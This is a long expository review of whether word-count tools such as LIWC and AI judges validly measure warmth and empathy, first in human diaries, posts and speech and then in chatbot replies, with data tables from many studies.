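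The result for positive words did not replicate in the second study, where their correlation with positive emotion was .05. Negative words still correlated between .21 and .30 with anger, sadness and stress. Tov and colleagues think the second study recorded events too rarely, about one every two days instead of two a day. This is plausible, but it does not explain why the correlations for negative words persisted with equally few events.

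The narrower categories had mixed results. LIWC's anger words correlated with reported anger in both studies, at .26 and .31. Its sadness words had almost no relation to reported sadness (.05 and .08), and the broad negative category predicted sadness much better than they did.

Tov and colleagues got more useful results from the program by combining categories. For example, they counted an entry as describing a good family event if it contained a family word and a positive word but no negative ones. On days with such an event, students in the first study rated their satisfaction with their family 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale. But the dictionary counted "friend" as a positive emotion word, so the method could never register "quarreled with a friend" as a negative event.

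Studies have also found weak relations between word counts and people's usual mood. Among 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users, use of LIWC's emotion words correlated at about .1 to .2 with scores on a standard questionnaire about how positive and negative people generally feel. Word use therefore accounted for about 1 to 4 percent of the variation in scores. The correlations were hardly stronger among people who said they often expressed emotion on social media.

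The strongest evidence that LIWC scores reflect lasting traits comes from a meta-analysis by Tackman and colleagues, which Sun and colleagues include in their review. It pooled writing and speaking tasks from several laboratories, with more than 4,300 people. Those who used more negative emotion words tended to score higher on depression and on negative emotionality (the tendency to become distressed easily). In a sample this large, even a correlation of .03 would be statistically significant, so the finding shows that the link exists but not that it is strong enough to describe an individual.

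In this research, counts of negative words have generally performed better than counts of positive ones, probably because people feel social pressure to sound cheerful. They write "great, thanks!" in all sorts of moods but are under less pressure to complain, so a complaint is better evidence of how they feel. This is a problem for measuring warmth, which analysts usually do by counting positive words. Developers also train chatbots to be pleasant, which is a much more systematic pressure to sound cheerful than the diary writers faced.

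### A billion tweets and the word "love"

Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, tested word counts on a sample so large that random errors should cancel out. They compared tweets from 1,208 American counties (1.29 billion tweets from 5.7 million users, according to their supplement) with 1.73 million answers to a Gallup survey about life satisfaction, happiness, worry and sadness.

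In counties where residents used more of LIWC's positive emotion words, people were *less* satisfied with their lives (*r* = −.21). Scores from LabMT, a list of about 10,000 common words that online workers had rated for happiness, had a slightly stronger negative correlation with life satisfaction (*r* = −.27). Greater use of LIWC's negative words was associated with lower life satisfaction, as expected.

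Much of the error came from three very common words, "lol", "love" and "good", which made up about a quarter of the positive emotion words that LIWC counted. Each was more common in less happy counties. When Jaidka and colleagues removed the three words from the dictionary, the correlation between its scores and happiness went from −.13 to .13. That is still weak, and the shorter list might do less well on new tweets because they chose the words after looking at the same data.

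Income and education seem to explain why "love" misled the dictionary. Its use correlated at −.34 with a county's life satisfaction, but at only −.03 once Jaidka and colleagues took income and education into account. The same explanation roughly fits the positive category as a whole. Its use correlated at −.40 with an index of income and education, and the index correlated at .59 with life satisfaction. If prosperity were the only thing that connected the words with satisfaction, the expected correlation would be:

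−.40 × .59 = −.24

The observed value was −.21, so the "positive emotion" score mostly indicated how poor a county was. Some gloomy-sounding words, such as "mortgage" and "taxes", were instead more common in prosperous places, where more people own homes and have income to tax.

Programs trained on examples did better than the fixed word lists. Two sentiment models trained on posts labelled by people gave results in the expected direction. Jaidka and colleagues also trained a model on the county surveys, and its predictions for counties left out of training had correlations of .51 to .64 with the four survey measures.

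They also trained a model on only the scores for LIWC's 73 categories, and it did almost as well (.46 to .58). So the word counts did contain a lot of information about well-being, but it was a mistake to assume that the positive emotion category would measure positive emotion. A model that learned from survey answers how much weight to give each category, including the grammatical ones, predicted well-being much better from the same counts. Some of that success came from picking up income and education, so even these predictions don't measure mood alone.

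The table collects the main results. Most of the figures are correlations, and those for speech over time are standardised coefficients.

| Text and comparison | Sample | Positive words and positive feeling | Negative words and negative feeling | Human judges and feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts over time (Kross and colleagues) | 311 people | No relation found | No relation found | Consistent relation |
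| Speech over time (Sun and colleagues) | 185 people | .00 | .01 | .37 positive, .16 negative |
| Speech, between people (Sun and colleagues) | 248 people | .02 | −.03 | .13 positive, .11 negative |
| Nightly diaries (Tov and colleagues) | 206 people | .19 | .09 to .32 | Not tested |
| Twice-weekly diaries (Tov and colleagues) | 139 people | .05 | .21 to .30 | Not tested |
| Tweets, between counties (Jaidka and colleagues) | 1,208 counties | −.21 (life satisfaction) | Expected direction | Not tested |

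### Checking the words one by one

Self-report may be the wrong standard for judging what a text expresses. A person can write a cheerful card on a miserable day, and a program that scores the card as cheerful is right. Kahn and colleagues' conclusion was about expression, as are most sensible claims about a chatbot's tone. The natural way to test such claims is to compare the program's scores with readers' judgements of the text.

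Tov and colleagues describe how Bantum and Owen compared LIWC with human coders on messages from an online discussion board for breast cancer patients. LIWC found at least 77 percent of the emotion words that the coders had marked, but its false-positive rates were between 57 and 76 percent. These rates are probably the share of LIWC's hits that the coders rejected, in which case most of the words it counted as emotional weren't expressing emotion. Later versions of the dictionary find more of the words that coders mark, but adding words to a list doesn't remove false hits.

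Schwartz and colleagues had a more favourable result. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, three people read 1,000 uses of LIWC's emotion words in context and judged that about 30 percent gave a false signal, because the word was either the wrong part of speech or had the wrong meaning. Automatically removing ambiguous words from the dictionary reduced the errors by about 23 percent.

Warren (2019), in *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier*, gives the example of "pretty", which counts as a positive word even in "pretty terrible". Sun and colleagues cite a study in which scores were more closely related to distress and depression after researchers removed "pretty", "like" and other words with common non-emotional meanings. A handful of words usually accounts for much of the score, so anyone who has to use a word list on chatbot replies could start by reading its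 most frequent matches in context, which takes an afternoon.

A low error rate would not guarantee a good measure, because errors can be concentrated in one place. Tov and colleagues describe an analysis of text messages sent to pagers on September 11, 2001. LIWC's anger score rose steeply during the day, which seemed to show growing public anger. Another researcher then found that many of the "angry" messages were the same automatic technical alert, sent repeatedly to one pager. LIWC counted the alert as angry because it contained the word "critical".

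Chatbots also repeat themselves. If a model opens thousands of replies with the same sentence, and a dictionary scores one of its words wrongly, the error appears thousands of times.

### The case for the defence

LIWC's developers can fairly say that many of these tests use the program for something it was never meant to do. *The Psychological Meaning of Words* (Tausczik and Pennebaker, 2010) presents it as a way to link everyday language with personality, social behaviour and thinking style using "massive amounts of text". That description does not claim that LIWC can measure one person's mood from 177 words. The developers also stress that the meaning of a count depends on the context.

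The results support the view that context matters. Emotion counts did best in diaries and in memories written on request, where people were writing about their own experiences. They did worst in ordinary talk, much of which concerns practical matters such as food orders and timetables, and on Facebook, where people comment on whatever they like. Researchers therefore can't assume that evidence from one kind of text applies to another. Sun and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend validating language measures separately for each setting and purpose.

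Emotion-word counts are particularly hard to interpret in chatbot replies, because a supportive reply often restates the reader's feelings, whereas most of the emotion words in a diary describe the writer. Of the kinds of text in these studies, diaries gave LIWC's emotion counts the most support, but they are probably the least like chatbot replies.

The argument for using scores on large aggregates is weaker. Aggregation removes random error, which may be enough when a researcher compares the same writers on the same subject at two times. It didn't help in the county study, where the groups used words differently. Among 2,321 individual Facebook users, Jaidka and colleagues found a correlation of .04 between LIWC's positive words and well-being. Between counties, with far more text, the correlation was larger but negative, the opposite of what a valid measure would show. Comparing the average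 scores of two AI models is more like comparing two counties than following one person, because each model phrases things in its own way.

Defenders can also argue that the scores are useful because they predict other things, even if they don't measure feelings. Kross and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both accept this. LIWC's emotion scores have correlated with economic hardship, the weather and the size of people's social networks. A company might likewise find that a tone score predicts which chatbot conversations end in a complaint. It could use the score for that purpose without knowing why it works, but the prediction alone wouldn't justify calling the score "warmth".

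Sun and colleagues also raise the possibility that emotion words reflect a part of emotion that people are not aware of and so can't report. This could be true, since different measures of emotion often agree poorly. But the idea needs some other measure that agrees with the word counts, and the listeners' ratings did not. Changes in a student's LIWC scores were related to changes in the listeners' ratings only for negative emotion, and those relations were tiny (0.07 for negative words and 0.09 for anger words). Comparing students with each other gave two more relations. Students who used more sadness words seemed to the listeners to feel more negative emotion (0.14), but those who used more anxiety words seemed to feel more positive emotion (0.15), the opposite of what one would expect. None of the four relations remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

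### What is missing when the writer is a model

Developers cannot use these studies to determine how warm or empathic a model is. Most used the writer's own report as the standard, and researchers accept such reports from people partly because other evidence supports them. In Sun and colleagues' study, for example, students reported feeling happier during hours when listeners who did not know about the reports also thought they sounded happier.

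A language model can fill in the same questionnaire, but its answers come from the same training as the replies the questionnaire is supposed to check. Training a model to sound caring may also train it to describe itself as caring. Its answers would then match its replies without showing how it treats a user in trouble. Researchers can compare a person's account of a bad day with what a friend noticed, but they have no accepted way to make a similar comparison for a model's inner state.

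Kross and colleagues' use of a panel of judges does carry over to chatbots. People can rate how warm or empathic a chatbot's replies seem, and a developer can check whether word-count scores agree with those ratings. If they disagree, the ratings are the better measure of how the replies come across, though they can't replace behavioural tests of the model's disposition.

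## Whether patterns in human writing hold in machine writing

A 2010 study of pager messages from September 11, 2001 is an early case of researchers treating machine-written text as evidence of human feeling. Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff ran LIWC on 573,000 records from more than 85,000 American pagers and found an apparent rise in anger. According to Mainz University's *Sadness, fear, anger*, they had expected a wave of sadness or fear instead. They knew the data contained technical codes and tried to deal with this by counting only the words LIWC recognised, but the apparent rise came largely from an automatic alert containing the word "critical".

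*Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis* (Pury, 2011) found 16,624 anger words in 280,074 of the messages, and 5,974 of them (35.9 percent) came from an automated alert asking someone to reboot a machine. The alerts began at 11:42 a.m. and by 3:30 p.m. were arriving about 552 times an hour. Total traffic fell during the afternoon, so by the last five minutes of the data the alerts made up about a sixth of all messages. Removing them lowered the correlation between time and anger words per message from .84 to .20.

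Part of the original finding held without the alerts. Messages contained about twice as many anger words after the first attack as before it (.039 and .019 per message), but the rate then hardly changed for the rest of the day. The original researchers conceded the flaw, as Pacific Standard's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed* reported. Pury had found it by accident while looking for signs of courage in the messages, which Excel displayed line by line.

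### What causes the wording

Psychologists infer a person's state from word counts because they think the state causes the wording. Clout, for example, relies on a link between high status and using "you" and "we" more and "I" less. *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies* (Graesser, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2014) linked higher rank to a focus on others and lower rank to a focus on oneself in five studies of small groups. The usual explanation, given in The American Scholar's *The Powerless I*, is that people with high status can take their position for granted, which leaves them more attention for others, while people with low status have to keep checking how they are coming across.

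A chatbot's pronouns have other causes. It may address the user as "you" throughout because training rewarded answering the user's questions, and avoid "I" because the developer has told it not to talk about itself. Removing that instruction could raise the rate of "I" without making the model more likely to defer to the user.

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested whether the pronoun pattern appears when models play people of different rank. They gave six models pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, and had each pair work on a task together. The table shows what percentage of the characters' words were "I", "me" or "my".

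| Model | Low-status role | High-status role | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.32 | 1.66 | −0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 1.15 | 0.77 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.48 | 2.39 | −0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.08 | 2.02 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.35 | 0.36 | +0.01 |

Four of the six models showed the human pattern, and the two GPT models showed it strongly. A link found in people can therefore hold in machine writing, at least when a model plays a role that people often play in its training data. This is little evidence of how deferential the model itself is when it answers a user.

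The pattern also fails in comparisons between models. Qwen's teachers and sous chefs used "I" far less than GPT-5's principals and head chefs, so applying the human rule would rank Qwen's subordinates above GPT-5's bosses.

Qwen's pronoun count also wrongly suggested that status made no difference. When Vijjini and colleagues had one character try to persuade the other, Qwen's characters gave in to a senior persuader 30.9 percent of the time and to a junior one 25.0 percent of the time. This difference was among the largest of the six models. The exact figures are uncertain because an AI judge decided who had been persuaded, and it matched human annotators in 83 percent of cases.

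### Measurement invariance

Before comparing two groups' average scores, researchers need evidence of *measurement invariance*, which means that a score has the same meaning in both groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving human tests to language models to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

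Formally, two writers with the same amount of an attribute should have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually test this with a simple model of each item on a test:

score = α + λ × attribute + error

Here α is the baseline, the score a writer with none of the attribute would get, and λ is how much the score rises for each extra unit of the attribute. If λ is equal in two groups, a given increase in the score reflects the same increase in the attribute in both. Comparing the groups' average scores also requires α to be equal.

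The pronoun rates above meet neither condition for measuring assigned status. The effect of status ranges from roughly zero to 0.66 points, and the baseline rate of "I" is about ten times higher in Llama 3.1 70B than in Qwen.

Similar average scores for people and models do not establish that a measure works for both. Sühr and colleagues show why, using personality questionnaires, which reverse some items so that agreeing with "I am talkative" and agreeing with "I am quiet" count in opposite directions. A model that gives the same answer to every item therefore scores near the middle of the scale, where most people are, without having anything like a human personality. Similarly, a chatbot that praises every question could get the same tone score as a nurse who is pleased with a patient's recovery.

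Most direct tests of invariance in language models have used questionnaires. In *Personality Without Persons?* (2026), Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues gave a Big Five personality inventory to 244 models. In people, the inventory separates five traits, including extraversion and agreeableness. In the models, four of the five were almost indistinguishable, correlating at .92 or higher, so the inventory was not measuring the same traits as in people.

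Invariance can also fail between two models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared models that answered questionnaires in place of particular people, under three conditions that gave the models different background information. In each condition, it counted the items whose λ differed significantly between two models. There were 18, 23 and 23 such items for gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4-Flash, but only 5, 3 and 0 for Gemma-4-31B-it and Qwen 3.5 Plus. Some pairs of models may therefore be comparable when others are not, so researchers have to test whether a given pair is.

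A questionnaire written specifically for models doesn't necessarily predict their behavior. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) based one on the ways models can behave and gave it to 25 models, but their answers didn't predict what they did.

Researchers can still report a comparison between models and people if they call it descriptive and do not assume invariance. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does this when it compares models' scores with those of 603,322 human respondents. Studies that run LIWC on human and machine replies could do the same. They could also test invariance by collecting human and machine replies that readers found equally warm and checking whether their LIWC scores were also equal.

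### What survives when a model rewrites a person's text

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) came close to testing whether patterns in human writing hold in machine writing in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. They had Gemini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 rewrite texts by people who had filled in questionnaires about their personality, empathy or moral values. The instructions were neutral, such as to rephrase the text or improve its grammar. Most rewrites stayed very close in meaning to the originals, according to an automatic measure of similarity. Since the writers' traits were the same for both versions, any change in the link between words and traits had to come from the rewriting.

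The empathy data were 711 short essays that people wrote in response to news articles. The essay writers also completed a standard empathy questionnaire covering perspective-taking, concern for others, personal distress and involvement in fiction. The table shows how some correlations changed when the models rephrased the essays.

| Trait and words | Original | Gemini | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
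| Perspective-taking and "we" | −.22 | −.17 | −.17 | −.13 |
| Perspective-taking and all pronouns | −.22 | −.06 | −.20 | −.03 |
| Concern for others and "we" | −.22 | −.13 | −.17 | −.11 |
| Personal distress and emotional words | .13 | .06 | .07 | .09 |

People who said they took others' perspectives used "we" less in their original texts, and this link weakened but survived when each of the three models rephrased them. The link between perspective-taking and pronouns in general almost disappeared in the rephrasings by Gemini and Llama 3 but not in those by GPT-3.5. The summary table in Sourati and colleagues lists this second link as having survived, which is true of GPT-3.5 but misleading for the other two. An analyst who wanted to use pronouns as a sign of empathy in edited text would need to know which model had edited it.

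All of these empathy results are less certain than their published confidence intervals make them look. The intervals are about as narrow as they would be if each of the 711 essays had a different author, but only 57 people wrote them, and one person wrote 72. If the essays counted as only 57 independent observations, a correlation would have to exceed about .26 to be significant, and none in the table does. The true uncertainty is somewhere between that of 57 independent observations and that of 711.

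The personality and morality data came from far more people, and some links in them hardly changed. The correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words was .19 before rewriting and .20 after, and the correlation between concern for purity and religious words stayed at .21. Some of the reported losses are also very small. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns became non-significant, but it fell only from .064 to .055. The gender difference in negative emotion words shrank much more, from a *d* of 0.25 to 0.09.

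Sourati and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original essays to predict whether a writer was high or low in empathy, then applied them to the rewrites. Accuracy fell from .657 to .603, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored .541, so the classifiers lost nearly half of their advantage over guessing. Their errors were also consistent in direction. They rated writers as less empathic when given the rewritten essays, on every part of the questionnaire except personal distress. If half the writers in a sample had used an AI editor, the classifiers would tend to rate that half as less empathic because of the editing alone.

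Rewriting is a fairly mild test because a person's feelings still determine much of the content. A reply written entirely by a chatbot has no human author whose traits could explain the wording.

### Comparing models with people

Studies comparing fully machine-written text with human text have produced conflicting LIWC results. An early study, *A Linguistic Comparison between Human and ChatGPT-Generated Conversations* (Sandler, Choung and colleagues, 2024), used 19,500 conversations between two copies of ChatGPT-3.5. These conversations averaged 64.79 on Clout, compared with 34.89 for matching human conversations. Sandler and colleagues interpreted the higher score as a sign of attention to others, and even of empathy, rather than status. The ChatGPT conversations were also about five times as long.

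In that study, people scored 63.99 on Authenticity and ChatGPT scored 52.49. Two years later, *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) tested six newer models and found that machine texts scored far above human ones, often above 90. The reversal could be due to the newer models or to the change in task, from conversations to texts that expressed particular emotions. Either way, the score depends on more than whether a machine wrote the text, so it is a mistake to call AI writing in general high or low in Authenticity.

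*Chatbots with personality?*, a Mainz University study published in November 2026, compares how people and models describe themselves. Boris Egloff, who also worked on the pager paper, is a co-author. The researchers gave questionnaires and open questions, in German, to 70 people and seven models. They questioned each model ten times, which gave 140 texts in total. The models presented themselves as more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable than the people did. Ten human raters who read the texts also scored the models higher on every trait in the study.

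The university describes the text measure only as a "computer-assisted linguistic analysis". The analysis found more articles, prepositions and time expressions in the models' texts, and more words about feelings, social relationships and leisure in the people's. A researcher who used words about feelings and relationships to measure warmth would probably rank the people higher, but the models scored higher on the agreeableness questionnaire. A simpler explanation than warmth for the difference in words is that people have relationships and leisure time to write about. The 70 machine texts also come from only seven models, so they provide much less evidence about models in general than 70 human texts do about people.

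### Restricted range

A score that reliably separates models from people may still be unable to rank the models if they differ very little in the attribute, a problem statisticians call *restricted range*. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27 for agreeableness on a five-point questionnaire. People averaged 3.66, with a standard deviation of 0.72. The three models' scores differed by at most 0.03 points, while repeated runs of a single model had a standard deviation of at least 0.13. Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between their 244 models accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in scores.

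Models' styles converge in external ratings as well as in questionnaire results. Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, scored leading models on 144 traits and found them all systematic, methodical and analytical in manner. Models' empathic replies also tend to follow a shared template.

Suppose readers rate the warmth of three models and of an average human writer from 0 to 100. A word-count score on the same scale follows their ratings, except that each model's phrasing habits raise or lower its score by a few points.

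| Writer | Warmth rated by readers | Effect of phrasing habits | Word-count score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Model A | 80 | −3 | 77 |
| Model B | 79 | +1 | 80 |
| Model C | 78 | +3 | 81 |

The score correctly places every model above the person, by at least 27 points, but it ranks the three models in reverse order. Its correlation with the readers' ratings is .99 across all four writers and −.96 across the models alone. A study that pooled human and machine replies could therefore report excellent agreement with human judgement, even though a developer who relied on the score would choose the coldest of the three models.

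Restricted range weakens a correlation even when no such habits get in the way. If a score correlates *r* with warmth among people, and warmth varies *u* times as much among models as among people, the expected correlation among models is:

*r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

This assumes that the score works the same way in both groups and has equally large errors in each. With *r* = .60 and *u* = .25, the result is about .18, and a developer would need roughly 120 models to distinguish that from zero.

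Models can differ in phrasing much more than those in the example do, as the tenfold difference in the use of "I" shows. Word-count scores may therefore differ widely between models that readers find equally warm. Researchers can test a wider range of warmth by including models deliberately made blunt or affectionate. If the score ranks those models correctly, it can detect large differences in warmth, but it may still fail to separate two ordinary assistants.

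## Empathy scores compared with human ratings of chatbot replies

To check whether a score matches readers' impressions of chatbots, researchers need replies that have both a score and human ratings. Bergner and colleagues nearly provide this. They applied LIWC and an AI judge (a language model prompted to rate texts) to supportive replies by people and models, then asked 431 people to rate a small selection of the replies.

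### Three ways to score supportive replies

Each reply responded to one of six comments from social media. Three were mild insults, such as "You are an idiot", and three wished the recipient dead. In the study, 604 lay writers each advised an imagined friend about one comment, and 216 mental health professionals each advised an imagined patient about three comments. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Pixtral 12B generated another 2,400 replies.

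Bergner and colleagues looked for three signals of empathic listening. Perspective-taking shows that the helper understands the situation, emotional validation treats the person's feelings as reasonable, and action orientation encourages the person to do something about the problem. GPT-4o rated every reply from 1 to 7 on each signal. The researchers also used LIWC scores, with Analytical Thinking for perspective-taking, Emotional Tone and Authenticity for validation, and Clout for action orientation.

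In the second study, participants imagined that they had received one of the comments and asked for help. Each participant read three replies, one each from GPT-4o, a lay writer and a professional, and rated them for the same signals, also from 1 to 7.

| Signal and measure | Models | Lay writers | Professionals | *d*, models and lay writers | *d*, models and professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
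| **Perspective-taking** | | | | | |
| LIWC Analytical Thinking | 35.83 | 21.75 | 25.60 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o's rating | 5.86 | 2.33 | 2.64 | 4.91 | 4.05 |
| Readers' rating | 4.95 | 4.11 | 4.23 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| **Emotional validation** | | | | | |
| LIWC Emotional Tone | 76.67 | 25.58 | 26.69 | 1.85 | 1.81 |
| LIWC Authenticity | 46.20 | 28.67 | 36.21 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o's rating | 5.92 | 2.60 | 2.44 | 4.51 | 4.67 |
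| Readers' rating | 5.25 | 4.38 | 4.07 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| **Action orientation** | | | | | |
| LIWC Clout | 76.10 | 55.21 | 63.43 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o's rating | 6.82 | 3.37 | 2.74 | 3.83 | 4.67 |
| Readers' rating | 5.22 | 3.67 | 3.61 | 0.93 | 1.01 |

The models scored higher than the people on every measure, but this agreement is weak evidence for LIWC's validity because the two groups wrote so differently that many features of the text would have separated them. For example, the models suggested 5.6 ways of coping per reply and the people 1.3, a larger gap (*d* = 3.42) than the gap in Tone.

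Tone's *d* of about 1.8 is more than twice the readers' figure for validation, but the two values aren't really comparable, so the difference doesn't show that Tone exaggerates the models' advantage. Readers disagree about the same reply, which increases the standard deviation of their ratings and so lowers *d*, while LIWC always gives the same text the same score.

GPT-4o and the readers both used seven-point scales, so their ratings are easier to compare. GPT-4o rated the models 3.2 to 4.1 points higher than the human groups, compared with 0.7 to 1.6 points for the readers. GPT-4o also gave about the same rating to nearly all the model replies, some of which it had written, and this uniformity raised *d* further.

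### Where the measures disagree

Comparing lay writers with professionals is a harder test, because these two groups wrote much more alike. The table below shows the professionals' average minus the lay writers' average, in standard deviations, calculated from the published figures.

| Signal | LIWC | GPT-4o | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | +0.15 (Analytical Thinking) | +0.21 | +0.08 |
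| Emotional validation | +0.04 (Tone), +0.24 (Authenticity) | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Action orientation | +0.24 (Clout) | −0.36 | −0.03 |

All four LIWC scores favour the professionals, although the difference in Tone could be due to chance. Readers found the professionals slightly less validating than the lay writers, the opposite of what Authenticity suggests. They saw no real difference in action orientation, although Clout favours the professionals and GPT-4o favours the lay writers. An analyst who used LIWC to choose between the two groups would therefore have picked the one that readers found slightly less validating.

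This evidence against LIWC is limited because participants rated only 54 replies, three from each source for each comment. Each human group therefore had 18 replies, and the statistical tests treat the ratings, not the replies, as the sample. A different set of 18 might have reversed a gap as small as 0.19. Bergner and colleagues also chose replies that were typical of their source in length and empathy scores, so the sample contains few unusually good or bad ones.

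The LIWC scores cover a different set of replies. The published LIWC statistics are consistent with a sample of about 1,852, which would be all 1,252 human replies but only 600 of the 2,400 model replies. The values labelled as standard deviations beside the LIWC averages, such as 0.94 for the models' Tone, are almost certainly standard errors. Calculating *d* for Tone from them would give about 47 instead of 1.85.

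The main text doesn't report how closely LIWC scores and readers' ratings agree for individual replies. Since the data are public, someone could calculate this for the 54 rated replies. A correlation across all of them would partly reflect the gap between GPT-4o and the people, so separate correlations for each source would be more useful. With 18 replies per source, each correlation would have to exceed about .47 to be significant.

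### Do the LIWC scores match the signals?

Even a strong correlation would leave the question of why these particular LIWC scores should measure these signals. Bergner and colleagues argue that frequent articles and prepositions, which raise Analytical Thinking, suggest deeper engagement with the situation. The published index gives odd results when applied to two invented sentences:

- "You must have felt that you could not tell anyone" is an attempt to imagine someone else's experience. Eight of its ten words are pronouns, auxiliary verbs or other words that lower the index, so it scores 30 − 80 = −50.
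- "The report form is in the settings menu at the top of the page" gives directions. Seven of its 14 words are articles or prepositions and one is an auxiliary verb, so it scores 30 + 50 − 7 = 73.

Nobody should score single sentences this way, but a long reply made of sentences like the first would also score low. Perspective-taking is mostly about people and what they think, which English expresses with pronouns and auxiliary verbs. The index may therefore lower a reply's score for the perspective-taking it is supposed to detect.

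The Authenticity score has a similar problem as a measure of validation, because it rises with the use of "I". "I'm sorry you had to read that" acknowledges the other person's distress but contains only one "I", while "I get these all the time and I just laugh" contains two and comes close to dismissing that distress.

The evidence for Clout is somewhat stronger. Bergner and colleagues had GPT-4o list the coping strategies in each reply, then used keywords to sort them into those that approach the problem (such as reporting the harasser) and those that avoid it (such as ignoring the comment). Approach strategies made up 65 percent of the models' suggestions, 44 percent of the professionals' and 26 percent of the lay writers', and the groups' Clout scores fall in the same order. But three groups would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. It is also hard to see how pronouns could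 produce the match, since "You should report it" and "You should ignore it" have the same pronouns but recommend opposite strategies.

### The template behind well-liked replies

Gueorguieva and colleagues instead labelled what each part of a reply does, and identified ten "tactics" for expressing empathy. The table gives an example of each from their codebook, along with the words an ordinary word list might pick up.

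| Tactic | Example | Words a list might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry" | "sorry" |
| Empowerment | "You've got this" | none |
| Validation | "You're not overreacting" | none |
| Information | "Flying is the safest form of travel" | "safest" |
| Paraphrasing | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" | "overwhelmed" |
| Reappraisal | "This is temporary" | none |
| Self-disclosure | "That happened to me too" | "me" |
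| Advice | "Definitely talk to your boss" | "talk" |
| Assistance | "I'm here for you" | none |
| Questioning | "How are you feeling?" | "feeling" |

In their first study, 27 people with degrees in psychology or related fields and three language models replied to 101 Reddit posts. Another 500 people rated the replies for empathy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71, and the models averaged 4.14 (Llama 3.1), 4.18 (GPT-4 Turbo) and 4.20 (Qwen 2.5). This is a typical result. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which all 19 effects favoured AI, by about half a standard deviation on average.

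They then looked at the order of the tactics and found that most of the models' replies fit one template:

1. The reply may open with an expression of feeling, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that".
2. It paraphrases and validates, in either order and any number of times.
3. It may add another expression of feeling or some encouragement.
4. It gives advice and information, with more paraphrasing.
5. It may return to validation, encouragement, reappraisal or expressions of feeling, and then to the tactics in step 4, up to twice.

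The template matched 83 to 90 percent of the models' replies in the first study, the set on which Gueorguieva and colleagues had developed it. It also matched 60 to 83 percent of replies from three newer models in a second study. It matched 40 percent of the replies by people with psychology training and 6 percent of highly rated Reddit comments.

The template is looser than these figures suggest. After step 4, its seven tactics can come in any order, so a reply can fail only because of how it begins or because it uses self-disclosure, questions or offers of help before the pattern is complete. Steps 1 to 4 alone ruled out 88 percent of the Reddit comments. The models stand out mainly because they begin by restating and accepting the user's feelings, move on to advice, and seldom ask questions or talk about themselves.

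People learn many of these habits in counselling courses. Desmond Ong, one of the researchers, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that AI "has learned all the right things to say". Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template explains the models' high ratings. This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because the researchers asked the models to write 100 to 150 words as a peer supporter and the people to write as a close friend, at any length. A better test would have people write some replies that follow the template and some that don't, and compare the ratings.

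### Why word lists miss paraphrasing and validation

The models' two most characteristic tactics are particularly hard to detect with a word list. Paraphrasing can even lower a reply's tone score because it repeats the user's emotion words. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's reply to someone who loses their temper over a video game includes the phrase "this intense rage and frustration".

A paraphrase shows understanding only if it is correct. Suppose a user writes that their sister has moved out and that their mother holds them responsible. One reply begins "Your sister left and your mother blames you", and another begins "Your mother left and your sister blames you". Both sentences contain the same words, so they get the same word-count scores, but only the first shows that the model has understood the message. A classifier that considers word order might score them differently, but it couldn't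 determine which was right without the user's message.

Validation often uses words with no emotional meaning of their own, as in "That makes sense". The same phrase can also have different functions. In the codebook, "You're not alone" counts as validation unless the writer is describing their own similar experience, in which case it counts as self-disclosure.

Adding "makes sense" to a custom dictionary would count some validating replies, but it would also wrongly count some replies about topics such as spreadsheets. Language models can use context to label tactics, although the one Gueorguieva and colleagues used was much less accurate for validation than for advice.

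### Words that predict readers' ratings

In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) looked for words that predicted readers' empathy ratings of chatbot replies. They had GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral reply to 120 Reddit posts on topics such as work, parenting and anxiety, and 202 people rated the replies for empathy from 1 to 5. They also ran LIWC on the replies, so the study directly tests whether emotion-word counts can distinguish between models.

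Word counts matched readers' ratings poorly. Readers rated Mistral lower (3.74) than GPT-4 (4.04) and Llama 2 (4.02), but the three models used positive emotion words at about the same rate. Mistral used negative emotion words more often than the others, by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, but the analysis of individual words suggests that negative words don't make replies less empathic.

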